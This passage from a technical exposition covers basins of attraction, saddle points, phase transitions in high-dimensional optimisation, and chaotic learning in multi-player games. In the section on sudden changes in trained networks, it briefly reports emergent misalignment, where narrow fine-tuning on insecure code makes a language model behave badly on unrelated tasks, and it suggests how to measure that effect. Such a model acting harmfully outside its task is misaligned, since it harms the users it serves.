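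Groisman also calculates that the largest ball around the in-phase state that fits inside its basin has radius π/√2, or about 2.2, for every n. A typical point of the basin is about 1.81√n from the attractor, which is 18 for n = 100. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 2.2 fills less than 10⁻⁸⁰ of the space. In most directions, a line from the attractor leaves the basin farther out, at a distance of roughly 7 by Groisman's large-n formula, which is still far less than 18.

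A random point lies about 18 from any given point in this space, so that distance alone is not evidence of tentacles. How often a path changes basins is better evidence. Groisman proves that the straight path from the in-phase state to a random point crosses about n/4 basin boundaries, or about 25 for n = 100. Most of these crossings cancel, because some raise the winding number by 1 and others lower it by 1.

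A random start also lies close to many boundaries. For n = 100, about three of the phase differences are within 0.1 radians of ±π, and the closest is typically within about 0.03. Moving a single oscillator by that amount usually changes which attractor is reached. The outcome is therefore very sensitive to the starting state, even though the boundaries are smooth and the motion is not chaotic.

These theorems do not yet cover the original ring, which has sine coupling. The same argument works there only if all the differences start below π/2 in size, which is almost never true of a random start. An earlier, partly rigorous argument supports the bell-curve law for the sine, but the results about shape remain unproved in that case. The proof also depends on a whole number that the flow conserves, and most loss functions have no such quantity.

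### How optimisers distort basins

Groisman's proof does not rely on simulation, but most of the evidence for tentacles in other systems does, and many of those simulations used a method that gives wrong basins. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, studied soft disks squeezed so tightly that they jam. The energy has many minima, each a different jammed arrangement. To find which minimum a given start leads to, researchers usually run a fast optimiser instead of following the gradient flow accurately.

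Suryadevara and colleagues compared two popular optimisers, FIRE and L-BFGS, with a differential-equation solver that controls its errors tightly. FIRE adds inertia to the descent, and L-BFGS uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature. Both were fairly accurate at finding the minimum that the gradient flow reaches in about ten dimensions or fewer, but their accuracy fell exponentially as the number of disks grew. Beyond about 64 disks, or 126 dimensions, they almost never found it. Neither reached the correct minimum from any of 640,000 starting points on a two-dimensional slice through the state space for 128 disks.

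Gradient descent with a standard step-size setting also failed at this size. With steps small enough to make it 98% accurate, it took far more computing time than the differential-equation solver.

The optimisers also made smooth boundaries look fractal. A smooth curve has dimension 1, but on slices for 128 disks the optimisers gave the boundaries an average dimension of about 1.3, compared with about 1.1 for the accurate solver. Suryadevara and colleagues conclude that the fractal basins reported earlier for these packings were artefacts. The basins they found with the accurate solver still have tentacles, but their boundaries are smooth.

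FIRE and L-BFGS still work as optimisers. They find real minima, and on average these had slightly lower energy than the ones the flow reaches. But an optimiser's basins can differ from those of the flow, even on the double well, so it is a mistake to treat them as the same.

Suryadevara and colleagues also warn against assuming that fractal basins explain sensitivity in machine learning. The fractal boundaries caused by large steps are not artefacts in the same sense, because the large-step method is itself what is being studied. But they are not evidence that gradient flow on the same loss has fractal basins.

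### A possible exception

Some stable states may have a basin that surrounds the state but has no long arms reaching far from it (a "head" without "tentacles"). Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti (2026), in *Rare but stable*, studied swarmalators, which are oscillators that move around a ring, so each has a phase and a position. Every swarmalator interacts with every other one.

The model has many stable patterns that a million random starts never reached. Tchinda Djeudjo and colleagues placed the system in one of these patterns and then displaced all the coordinates at random. The system returned to the pattern after small displacements, up to about 0.46/q per coordinate for a pattern with q twists. For larger displacements, the probability of returning fell to zero and stayed there. In the ring with sine coupling, the system still returns from some distant starts, which indicates that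 the basin has tentacles.

This is weak evidence against the prediction of Zhang and Strogatz, because the argument for tentacles is about how basins fill the state space, and the basins of most of the hidden patterns have zero or undetectable volume. These patterns are only neutrally stable, meaning that small displacements in most directions neither grow nor shrink, so they are not attractors in the usual sense.

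### Small changes at the start of network training

A neural network has too many weights for anyone to map its basins, but we can test whether two nearby starting states lead to the same solution. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Butterfly Effect*, using ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10 photographs. They made two copies of a network, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order, so that the initial change was the only difference.

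They compared the trained copies by measuring the loss barrier between them. This is how far the loss rises, along a straight line from one set of final weights to the other, above the level expected from the losses at the two ends. If there is no barrier, the two solutions probably lie in the same valley of the loss.

Changing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale was enough to produce a large barrier, and so was changing a single weight. The same changes had a much smaller effect when Kwok and colleagues made them only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale still produced a barrier.

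Despite the paper's title, this is not clear evidence of chaos. Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The positive Lyapunov exponents that Jiménez-González and colleagues measured describe only the first few dozen steps, at large step sizes. The modified ring shows that a starting point close to many smooth boundaries can be just as sensitive without chaos, but nobody has tested whether this explains how networks behave.

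A longer warm-up, in which the step size rises gradually from a small value, made training less sensitive, as did a wider and shallower network. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the barriers. Networks already trained on another task are usually far more stable. However, when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models (trained them further on a specific task), more pretraining made the models less stable for some language tasks.

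### When different solutions are equivalent

Two sets of weights can be far apart and still compute the same function. The most common reason is that the neurons in a hidden layer are interchangeable (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Structural Symmetries*). If we reorder the neurons and their outgoing connections to match, the output does not change. A layer of ten neurons has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent orderings.

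Equivalent networks can still have a barrier between them. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute tanh(3x) − tanh(x), and swapping the neurons leaves this function unchanged. But halfway along the straight line between the two versions, both neurons have an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 0, so the network outputs zero for every x.

A barrier therefore shows a real difference between networks only if it remains after we match their neurons. Kwok and colleagues searched for the best matching between their diverged copies, but the barriers did not shrink. The networks' internal signals also differed. The researchers conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, although their search may have missed a better matching.

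For networks trained from independent random starts, matching neurons often works better. Entezari and co-authors conjectured in 2022 that the solutions share one valley once their neurons are matched. *BUMP* (2026) reports that the first demonstration covered only networks with one kind of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width, and that later work extended it to other networks.

Transformers have other symmetries besides reordering. For instance, we can rotate the coordinates of their internal signals if we adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses these symmetries to find paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) reports barriers near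 zero for language models with 160 million parameters and small barriers for models with billions.

Networks that share a valley, with no barrier between them, can still compute different functions and so give different answers on individual examples. Bürgin and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which two networks agree closely on the kind of data they were trained on but differ elsewhere.

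*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different random seeds. The models' predictions converged sharply early in training, then diverged. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did.

Models that reach nearly the same loss can still generalise very differently after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. No fine-tuning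 example mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test examples did. The models' best accuracies on this test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

The difference lay in how the models represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy the internal signals of a good one, their accuracy rose to about 0.28. Copying only the good model's outputs left it at about 0.07.

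For a network, estimating how often training produces a desired behaviour is therefore more useful than estimating how often it reaches a particular set of weights. The method is the same as for basin stability. In Yang and Park's experiment, 15 of the 278 runs (5.4%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points) scored at least 0.30. This estimate covers random data orders as well as random starting weights, and Yang and Park found that neither alone determines the outcome. Starting weights that did well with one data order did not reliably do well with another.

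## Saddle points and phase transitions in high-dimensional descent

A trajectory often passes near saddle points on its way to a minimum. Random gradient systems have exponentially more saddles than minima. Descent slows near each saddle because the gradient there is close to zero.

### Why low stationary points tend to be minima

A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. It is a minimum if all N eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and some are negative. A minimum therefore has to meet N conditions at once.

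Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, calculated the average number of stationary points that a random Gaussian loss has at each loss value. For large N, the Hessian's eigenvalues at a stationary point follow a semicircular distribution. The loss at that point shifts the centre of the distribution without changing its width. If the loss at a point is far below average, the loss nearby is usually higher, which raises all the eigenvalues together.

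At a stationary point with average loss, the semicircle of Hessian eigenvalues is centred on zero, so the loss curves downward in half of all directions. This share falls to about 20% halfway down from the average loss to a critical level, and to about 2% nine-tenths of the way down. Below the critical level, the whole semicircle lies to the right of zero, and typical stationary points are minima.

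Across all heights, minima make up roughly e^(−N) of the average total number of stationary points, which is one in 22,000 for N = 10 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for N = 100. Most of these minima lie somewhat above the critical level, where saddles still outnumber them, rather than among the lowest points.

The pattern also depends on how large a region we search. *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (Azaïs and Delmas, 2025) proves that there are three regimes, determined by how fast the region's volume grows with the dimension. Stationary points form layers in only one of these regimes, with the height depending on the number of downward directions.

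Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, applied these ideas to neural networks at a time when many researchers blamed poor local minima for slow training. They searched for stationary points of a small network's loss on reduced versions of the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. As in the random model, points with a higher loss had more downward directions. But the eigenvalues did not follow a semicircle, and many were close to zero, so the loss around these points was nearly flat in many directions. The experiment supports the link between higher loss and more downward directions for one small architecture, but does not rule out bad minima in other networks.

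They found the stationary points with Newton's method, which divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. Where the curvature is negative, this reverses the step. On ½(x² − y²), Newton's method jumps from any point to the saddle at the origin. To avoid saddles, Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the absolute value of the curvature, which sends (x, y) to (0, 2y), away from the saddle.

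### How long descent takes to leave a saddle

Ordinary gradient descent moves away from a saddle along every downward direction. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the loss ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y². Up to a constant, this is the double well in y with an added x direction that curves upward, so the hump between the wells becomes a saddle at the origin. With small steps, descent converges to the saddle only if it starts on the line y = 0, which happens with probability zero for a random start.

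A saddle is strict if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues prove that if the curvature never exceeds L and the step size η is below 1/L, gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle.

The proof begins near the saddle, where the starting points that converge to it lie on a lower-dimensional surface, which has zero volume. A starting point farther away converges to the saddle only if a later iterate lands on this surface. When η is below 1/L, the update is invertible and its inverse is smooth, so the set of points that land on the surface after any given number of steps also has zero volume. The union of these sets over all numbers of steps still has zero volume. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to saddles that form continuous surfaces, and *First-order Methods Almost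 Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends it to several other optimisers.

The theorem does not limit how long descent takes to escape a saddle. In the example with η = 0.1, each step near the saddle multiplies y by about 1.1. Descent takes about 48 steps to reach y = 0.1 from y = 0.001, and about 121 steps from y = 10⁻⁶. The number of steps grows only logarithmically as the starting value of y shrinks, so a single saddle rarely causes a long delay.

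Gradient descent can take much longer to escape a chain of saddles than a single one. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, begin with a loss that equals −γx₁² + Lx₂² near its first saddle. To leave, x₁ has to grow, and each step multiplies it by 1 + 2ηγ. Meanwhile, each step multiplies x₂ by 1 − 2ηL, so x₂ is tiny by the time descent reaches the second saddle, where x₂ has to grow instead. Getting past both saddles therefore takes at least (L + γ)/γ times as long as getting past the first.

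With d such saddles, the delays multiply, by a factor of about 3.7 per saddle in the construction Du and colleagues use for their proof. Descent therefore needs at least 136,000 steps for ten saddles and 69 billion for twenty. It does eventually reach a minimum, consistent with Lee and colleagues' theorem, but too slowly to be practical.

Adding noise keeps gradient descent from taking longer to leave each successive saddle. Perturbed gradient descent makes a small random jump whenever the gradient is small and it has not jumped recently, which restores the coordinates that shrank near earlier saddles. Jin and co-authors proved in 2017 that if the smoothness constants stay fixed, the number of steps grows only as the fourth power of the logarithm of the dimension. In simulations with five and ten dimensions, Du and colleagues found that the delay grew by a constant factor from one saddle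 to the next without noise and stayed about the same with it.

Minibatches also add noise, but not necessarily in a direction that leads away from the saddle. Du and colleagues expect that minibatch training can still take exponential time in the worst case unless its noise has a component in every direction.

Descent can be exponentially slow even in two dimensions. Zuo (2020) constructs a two-dimensional loss with this property in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*. The examples need a path that shrinks a coordinate before that coordinate has to grow, and ordinary losses may not have such a path.

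### The cost of finding a stationary point

Suppose that the curvature is at most 1 and the loss starts at most 1 above its lower bound. The descent lemma then guarantees that gradient descent finds a point with a gradient no longer than ε within 2/ε² steps, or 20,000 steps for ε = 0.01. That point could be a minimum or a saddle.

In one dimension, bisection is far faster. Suppose the slope at the start is −ε or steeper. The loss can fall by at most 1, so its average slope over an interval of length 2/ε is at least −ε/2. The same bound must hold on at least one half of the interval, which we find by comparing the loss at the ends and the midpoint. We keep that half and repeat. If the slope at a midpoint is small, we stop. If it is steeply positive, the slope has changed sign, and we bisect on the sign instead. The curvature limits how fast the slope can change, so the search must end before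 the interval is shorter than ε/2. For ε = 0.01, this takes at most 16 halvings.

*On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of p-th Order Hölder Smooth* (Zhou and Suzuki, 2026) describes how the minimum number of evaluations required depends on the dimension. The table gives this number up to constant factors.

| Dimensions | Gradients only, no randomness | Gradients and loss values |
|---|---|---|
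| 1 | 1/ε² | log(1/ε) |
| 2 | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| about 1/ε² or more | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

*The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (Hollender and Zampetakis, 2023) shows that finding a stationary point in two dimensions takes on the order of 1/ε queries. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, 2017) proves the high-dimensional lower bound, which holds even for randomised methods. In one dimension, however, choosing points at random reduces the number of queries a gradient-only method needs from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

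Gradient descent's convergence guarantee does not depend on the number of dimensions, but methods that are faster in low dimensions lose their advantage in high dimensions. Bisection can find a point where the slope along one line is small, but in many dimensions the gradient there can still be large in other directions. On the hardest losses, a method can only find these directions one after another. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (2025) shows that evaluating many points in parallel does not help.

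### Why high precision is hard even in two dimensions

For n correct decimal digits, ε = 10⁻ⁿ. Bisection takes time proportional to n, but 1/ε² = 10²ⁿ grows exponentially in n. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) studied whether a fast high-precision method like bisection exists on the unit square, where a solution can also be a boundary point from which moving downhill would leave the square.

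They prove that this problem is complete for the class PPAD ∩ PLS, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Problems in PLS always have a solution because some quantity cannot keep falling forever, and problems in PPAD have one for much the same reason that a continuous map of a square into itself has a fixed point. Computer scientists have good reason to think that the intersection is hard. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (2026) notes that this hardness would follow from assumptions used in cryptography, such as the difficulty of learning with errors.

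Hollender and Zampetakis show that the problem on the whole plane is PLS-complete, and so at least as hard. With enough variables, the problem can be hard even for simple losses. *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients* (2026) proves the same kind of hardness for non-convex quadratic functions on a hypercube, even when their coefficients are small whole numbers.

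These results matter little for neural network training, which needs only a few digits of precision. At fixed precision, gradient descent finds a stationary point in polynomial time in any number of dimensions.

### Order parameters

When the data are noisy or scarce, the minimum of the loss may be unrelated to the quantity we want to estimate. As noise falls or the amount of data grows, solutions can become useful, and in high-dimensional problems this change is often a phase transition.

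Physicists describe a phase transition with an order parameter, a number that summarises the collective state and is zero in one phase but not in the other. For the Kuramoto oscillators, we can draw each oscillator's phase angle as an arrow of length 1 and average the arrows. The order parameter is the length of this average, which is close to zero if the angles are spread evenly and 1 if they are all equal.

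A phase transition, unlike a bifurcation, is sharp only in the limit of many variables. Detecting one therefore requires plotting the order parameter against a control parameter at several system sizes and checking that the change steepens as the system grows.

### A signal hidden in a noisy matrix

The spiked matrix is a standard example. Let v be an unknown vector of length 1 in N dimensions, and suppose that we observe the matrix

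Y = s·vvᵀ + W

where s is the strength of the signal and W is a symmetric matrix of random noise, scaled so that its eigenvalues fill the range from −2 to 2. We estimate v by the top eigenvector u of Y, the one with the largest eigenvalue λ. The order parameter is the squared overlap (u·v)², which is 1 for a perfect estimate and about 1/N for a random guess.

To find the overlap, we rearrange Yu = λu into

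u = s(v·u)(λI − W)⁻¹v

Taking the inner product of both sides with v gives 1 = s·G(λ), where G(λ) = vᵀ(λI − W)⁻¹v. For large N and λ above 2, random matrix theory gives G(λ) = (λ − √(λ² − 4))/2. This function is 1 at λ = 2 and falls toward zero as λ increases, so G(λ) = 1/s has a solution above 2 only if s is above 1, and that solution is λ = s + 1/s.

Since u has length 1, the same formula for u gives (u·v)² = −1/(s²G′(λ)). At the solution, −G′(λ) is 1/(s² − 1), so

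(u·v)² = 1 − 1/s²

The squared overlap between the top eigenvector and v is about 0.17 at s = 1.1, 0.56 at s = 1.5 and 0.75 at s = 2. When s is below 1, no eigenvalue separates from the noise, and the top eigenvector carries no information about v in the limit of large N. The transition at s = 1 occurs when the signal is half as strong as the noise's largest eigenvalue, 2.

The top eigenvector of Y minimises −½uᵀYu over vectors of length 1. The stationary points of this loss are the eigenvectors, and all except the top one are strict saddles. The eigenvector with the k-th largest eigenvalue has k − 1 downward directions, so lower saddles have fewer of them, as in the random model. Descent with small steps reaches the global minimum from almost every start, but if s is below 1, that minimum is useless for estimating the signal.

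### When descent needs more data than the best algorithm

In other problems, the data contain enough information to determine the solution, but descent fails to find it. One example is phase retrieval, which arises in crystallography and astronomy. The task is to recover a signal w* with N components from M measurements |x·w*|, where each x is a known random vector. The absolute value removes the sign of each product, so w* and −w* fit the data equally well. The control parameter is α = M/N, the number of measurements per unknown.

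In *From Zero to Hero*, Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024) analyse gradient descent on a loss that compares the squares of the predicted and measured values. They track the overlap m between the estimate and the signal, scaled so that m is 1 or −1 when recovery is perfect. At a random start, m is about 1/√N.

Below α = 0.5, no method does better than guessing. Above 1.13, an algorithm called approximate message passing recovers the signal perfectly. Gradient descent from a random start needs α of about 6.55 in the limit of infinite N, almost six times as many measurements as approximate message passing.

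The failure has to do with how the Hessian changes during descent. At a random start, most of its eigenvalues form a continuous band. If α is above 1.13, one eigenvalue separates from the bottom of the band, as the largest eigenvalue does in the spiked matrix. This eigenvalue is negative, so the loss curves downward along its eigenvector, which points partly toward the signal.

As the loss falls, this eigenvalue moves back into the band, and the useful direction disappears. At α ≈ 5.05, this happens after a time of about 3, where each step takes time η. The overlap grows like e^(ct)/√N for some constant c, so it takes a time proportional to ln N to become large. With infinite N, the direction always disappears before the overlap becomes large, and descent gets stuck at a poor minimum with almost no curvature in its flattest direction. Above α = 6.55, these poor minima turn into saddles with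 one downward direction, which leads to the signal.

Finite systems do much better because ln N grows slowly. A random start has an overlap of about 0.02 for N = 2,048 and about 0.001 for N = 1,000,000. At the same growth rate, the larger system needs less than twice as long to reach a large overlap. In one run with N = 2,048 and α = 3.1, descent increased the overlap to about 0.4 while the loss was still on a plateau, and then recovered the signal.

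To test this explanation, Bonnaire and colleagues held the overlap at zero for 60,000 steps, so that descent could not use the early direction, and then removed the constraint. Recovery then required α of about 5.5, which is much closer to the prediction, although they could not fully explain the remaining gap. When they started descent along the useful eigenvector instead of at random, recovery began at about α = 2.14, so much of the disadvantage comes from the starting point.

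The exact thresholds depend on the loss function, and the value of 6.55 relies on simulations to sample the poor minima. A calculation with methods from statistical physics gave 6.9. But the example shows that a high-dimensional loss can have bad minima that trap descent, so the fact that low stationary points tend to be minima doesn't guarantee that all minima are good.

### How a few variables can describe millions

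The overlap m summarises N weights in one number. In some problems, a few such summary variables obey equations that involve only those variables, so we can predict training without following each weight.

A linear model with N weights shows how this works. At each step it receives a new example, with N independent standard normal inputs x and a target x·w* plus noise of variance σ². Let r be the squared distance between the current weights w and the correct weights w*. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes r, on average, to approximately

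r − 2ηr + η²N(r + σ²)

The second term is the progress that descent makes on the full loss. The third is the cost of using one random example, and it contains N because the input vector has a squared length of about N. If we set η = c/N and measure time t in units of N steps, we get

dr/dt = −2cr + c²(r + σ²)

The fluctuations of individual examples largely cancel over N steps, leaving a relative error of order 1/√N. With a million weights, this single equation therefore predicts r to within roughly 0.1%.

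If c is small, the c² term is negligible, and r follows gradient flow on the full loss. Otherwise, the term makes r settle at cσ²/(2 − c) instead of zero if c is below 2, and diverge if c is above 2. The sharpness of the full loss is 1, so descent on that loss would be stable for any η below 2, whatever the dimension. When each step uses a single example, sampling noise lowers the limit to about 2/N, so the largest stable η shrinks as dimensions are added. For a million weights, it is about two millionths.

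Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, prove limits of this kind for more complicated problems, including spiked matrices and small two-layer classifiers. They also find a critical scale for the step size, below which the summary variables follow gradient flow on the full loss. At that scale, a correction appears that can change which equilibria exist or are stable. In some of their examples, the chance that a random start ends at a poor solution does not vanish as N grows.

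The equations can also include randomness. Near an equilibrium, small fluctuations may matter more than the average motion. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) shows that in phase retrieval with a new measurement at each step, the step size and noise level determine whether such an equilibrium attracts or repels.

If a few equations for summary variables describe the system in the limit of large N, a bifurcation in those equations is a phase transition of the full system. In the linear model, this happens at c = 2, where the equilibrium moves to infinity.

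The reduction is simplest when every step uses new data. When descent reuses the same measurements, as in the study by Bonnaire and colleagues, the estimate becomes correlated with them, so the overlap alone no longer determines the next step. For a large network trained on text or photographs, we usually do not know which variables to track, or whether a small set would be enough.

### Sudden changes in trained networks

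Neural networks can also change abruptly during training, in what researchers often call phase transitions. Farid gives two examples from 2022. Power and co-authors reported grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later, and quickly, learns to answer new examples. Olsson and co-authors described the sudden formation of induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A similar question is whether emergent misalignment also develops abruptly. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks.

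By itself, a sudden drop in loss is weak evidence for a phase transition, because leaving a single saddle also looks sudden. In the two-variable example with η = 0.1, suppose descent starts at x = 0 and y = 10⁻⁶. The loss makes only about 2% of its eventual drop in the first 120 steps or so, then most of the rest within about 30 steps. Dauphin and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks showed the same pattern. In one case, the hidden units initially computed similar functions, and the error stayed on a plateau until those functions became different.

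The choice of score can also make gradual progress look abrupt. If a network has to get ten digits right and its errors are independent, raising its accuracy per digit from 80% to 95% increases the share of fully correct answers from 11% to 60%.

In high dimensions, escape from a saddle can look more like a phase transition. If a random start has an overlap of about 1/√N with the escape direction, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to ln N, while the drop that follows takes about the same time for any N. The drop therefore takes up a smaller fraction of the run as N grows, though this sharpening is slow. The drop also happens at a particular time in training, not at a critical value of a control parameter.

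Farid calls a loss spike a bifurcation only if some parameter can be shown to cross a stability threshold. An equally strict test for grokking would be to measure accuracy on new examples while varying the amount of training data, and check whether accuracy changes more steeply in larger networks. For emergent misalignment, the order parameter could be the share of harmful answers, and the control parameter the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. If a single model's answers change within a few steps of fine-tuning, the model may only be leaving a saddle point.

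## Several learners adapting to one another

With small enough steps, gradient descent on one fixed loss cannot cycle, because the loss falls at every step. This guarantee does not extend to several learners that each descend their own loss. When one learner moves, the losses of the others change, so a step that lowers one loss can raise another. This happens when firms set competing prices, when drivers choose between roads and when engineers train two neural networks against each other.

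### A game in which smaller steps do not help

In the earlier game, one player adjusts x to lower the product xy and the other adjusts y to raise it. At x = y = 0, neither player can gain by moving alone, because the product stays zero. This point is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

In continuous time, dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, and the players circle this equilibrium for ever at a constant distance. If they instead take simultaneous steps of size η,

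x → x − ηy
y → y + ηx

the squared distance from equilibrium becomes (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), which is above 1 for every η. As *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes, the updates diverge at any learning rate. At η = 0.1, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Taking 10,000 steps of 0.01 covers the same stretch of time and increases the distance by only 65%, but the growth never stops.

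These updates are not gradient steps on any single function. The Jacobian of the velocity (−y, x) has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so it is not symmetric, whereas a Hessian would be. Its eigenvalues are ±i, so an update with step size η has eigenvalues 1 ± iη, which lie outside the unit circle.

Without a common loss, a Lyapunov function may exist but is not guaranteed. If we add ½μx² to the first player's loss and ½μy² to the second's, the players still have no common loss, but in continuous time the squared distance from the origin now falls at the rate 2μ(x² + y²). Simultaneous steps converge if the step size η is below 2μ/(1 + μ²), or about 0.198 for μ = 0.1.

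The order of moves matters too. In the original game, if the second player responds to the new x instead of the old one, the quantity x² − ηxy + y² stays constant. For η below 2, the players then move around an ellipse without converging or diverging.

### Learning in games with random payoffs

To see how often learning fails to settle in less special games, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players with 50 possible moves each. They drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. The players learned by experience-weighted attraction, a rule that behavioural economists have fitted to the way people play simple games. Each player keeps a score Qᵢ, called an attraction, for every move i, and updates it after each round:

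Qᵢ → (1 − α)Qᵢ + (expected payoff of move i against the opponent's current strategy)

The player then chooses move i with probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ). The memory loss α is 0 if all past rounds count equally and 1 if only the latest counts. When the intensity of choice β is 0, the player ignores the scores, and when it is large, the player almost always picks the highest-scoring move. A third parameter, Γ, describes the game. With two players, it is the correlation between their payoffs for the same outcome, from −1 in a zero-sum game to 1 when their interests are identical.

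The state consists of two lists of 50 probabilities, each summing to 1, so the state space has 98 dimensions. The strategies usually settled when Γ was near −1 and memory was short. With longer memory and Γ closer to 0, they usually cycled or became chaotic, as Galla and Farmer confirmed by computing Lyapunov exponents. In the most complex example, some moves had probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then briefly became very likely.

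In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found chaos even in games with two players and two moves each. They trace it to a cycle of best responses combined with fast adaptation. Matching pennies has such a cycle. One player wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the losing player wants to switch, so players who adapt quickly keep moving round the four outcomes.

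The number of moves matters more for prediction. A player who faces a cycle or low-dimensional chaos could learn the pattern from past play and exploit it. Galla and Farmer argue that learning the pattern would take an unrealistic amount of data if the attractor has many dimensions. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any algorithm, but they simulated only one family of learning rules.

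Galla and Farmer also compared their parameters with values fitted to human players in experiments, and suggested that people may make real decisions near or inside the chaotic range. Most of the experiments used games with few moves, so this is an extrapolation.

### What happens as players are added

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended this work to p players. The correlation between any two players' payoffs is now Γ/(p − 1), so Γ = −1 still means all payoffs sum to zero. The outcome depends mainly on the sign of Γ and the ratio α/β, which measures how quickly players forget relative to how strongly they respond.

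| | Large α/β (short memory) | Small α/β (long memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Γ < 0 (competing interests) | one stable fixed point | mostly chaos, with cycles near the boundary |
| Γ > 0 (shared interests) | one stable fixed point | many stable fixed points |

The lower right of this table resembles the random flows in which a strong enough gradient part allows many stable equilibria.

The simulations covered only small games, because a game with p players and N moves per player has pNᵖ payoffs. Ten players with ten moves each would need a table of 100 billion numbers. Sanders and colleagues simulated games with two, three, four and five players, who had 50, 12, 6 and 4 moves each, respectively. They ran each setting from 500 random starting points for up to 500,000 steps, and counted a run as chaotic if they detected neither a fixed point nor a cycle. The range of parameters over which the runs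 did not converge grew with the number of players.

For larger games they relied on a calculation. Using methods from statistical physics, they found where the fixed point loses stability as N tends to infinity and the learning steps become very small. For Γ = 0, this happens at

α/β = √(e(p − 1))

which is about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16 for 100. When p is large, the boundary is almost the same for every Γ between −1 and 0. Any fixed ratio α/β therefore becomes unstable once there are enough players. Since α cannot exceed 1, the range of stable values shrinks to nothing. At β = 0.05, the formula puts this point at about 148 players, although its assumption that α is small fails well before then.

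The calculation applies only to negative Γ and does not show what replaces the fixed point. The evidence that chaos replaces it comes from the simulations, which had at most five players. The calculated boundary matched the simulations well for two players with 50 moves, but somewhat overstated the unstable range for five players with four moves.

The result also depends on how β changes as players are added. A move's expected payoff is an average over all combinations of the other players' moves, so each extra player makes the differences between moves about √N times smaller. Sanders and colleagues assume that players compensate by responding √N times more strongly, and the β in their formula excludes this increase. If players did not compensate, a third player in a game with 50 moves would raise the effective α/β about sevenfold but the boundary only about 1.4-fold, making the fixed point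 more stable. Extra players therefore make chaos more likely in this model only if everyone responds to ever smaller differences in payoff.

In linear control, the number of players seems to matter less. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) considers several controllers that act on one linear plant, each with its own quadratic cost. The recursion that computes their equilibrium gains fairly often ends in a cycle of gains instead of a single set. In simulations, the length of the cycle depended little on the number of controllers or state variables. The periodic gains still stabilise the plant, but if the controllers recompute their plans at every step and apply only the first gain, the state can temporarily grow.

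### Chaos with a common potential

Learners can become chaotic even when they share a function to descend. In one congestion game, many drivers choose between two roads, and the delay on each is proportional to its traffic. Let x be the share of drivers on the first road and b the share at which the delays are equal, which is the Nash equilibrium. The drivers' incentives come from a single function, called the potential, which is (x − b)² up to scale and an added constant. Drivers who adapt continuously move downhill on it and converge.

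Drivers who adapt once a day can overshoot. With the multiplicative weights update, which is experience-weighted attraction without memory loss, the share changes from one day to the next by

x → x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b)))

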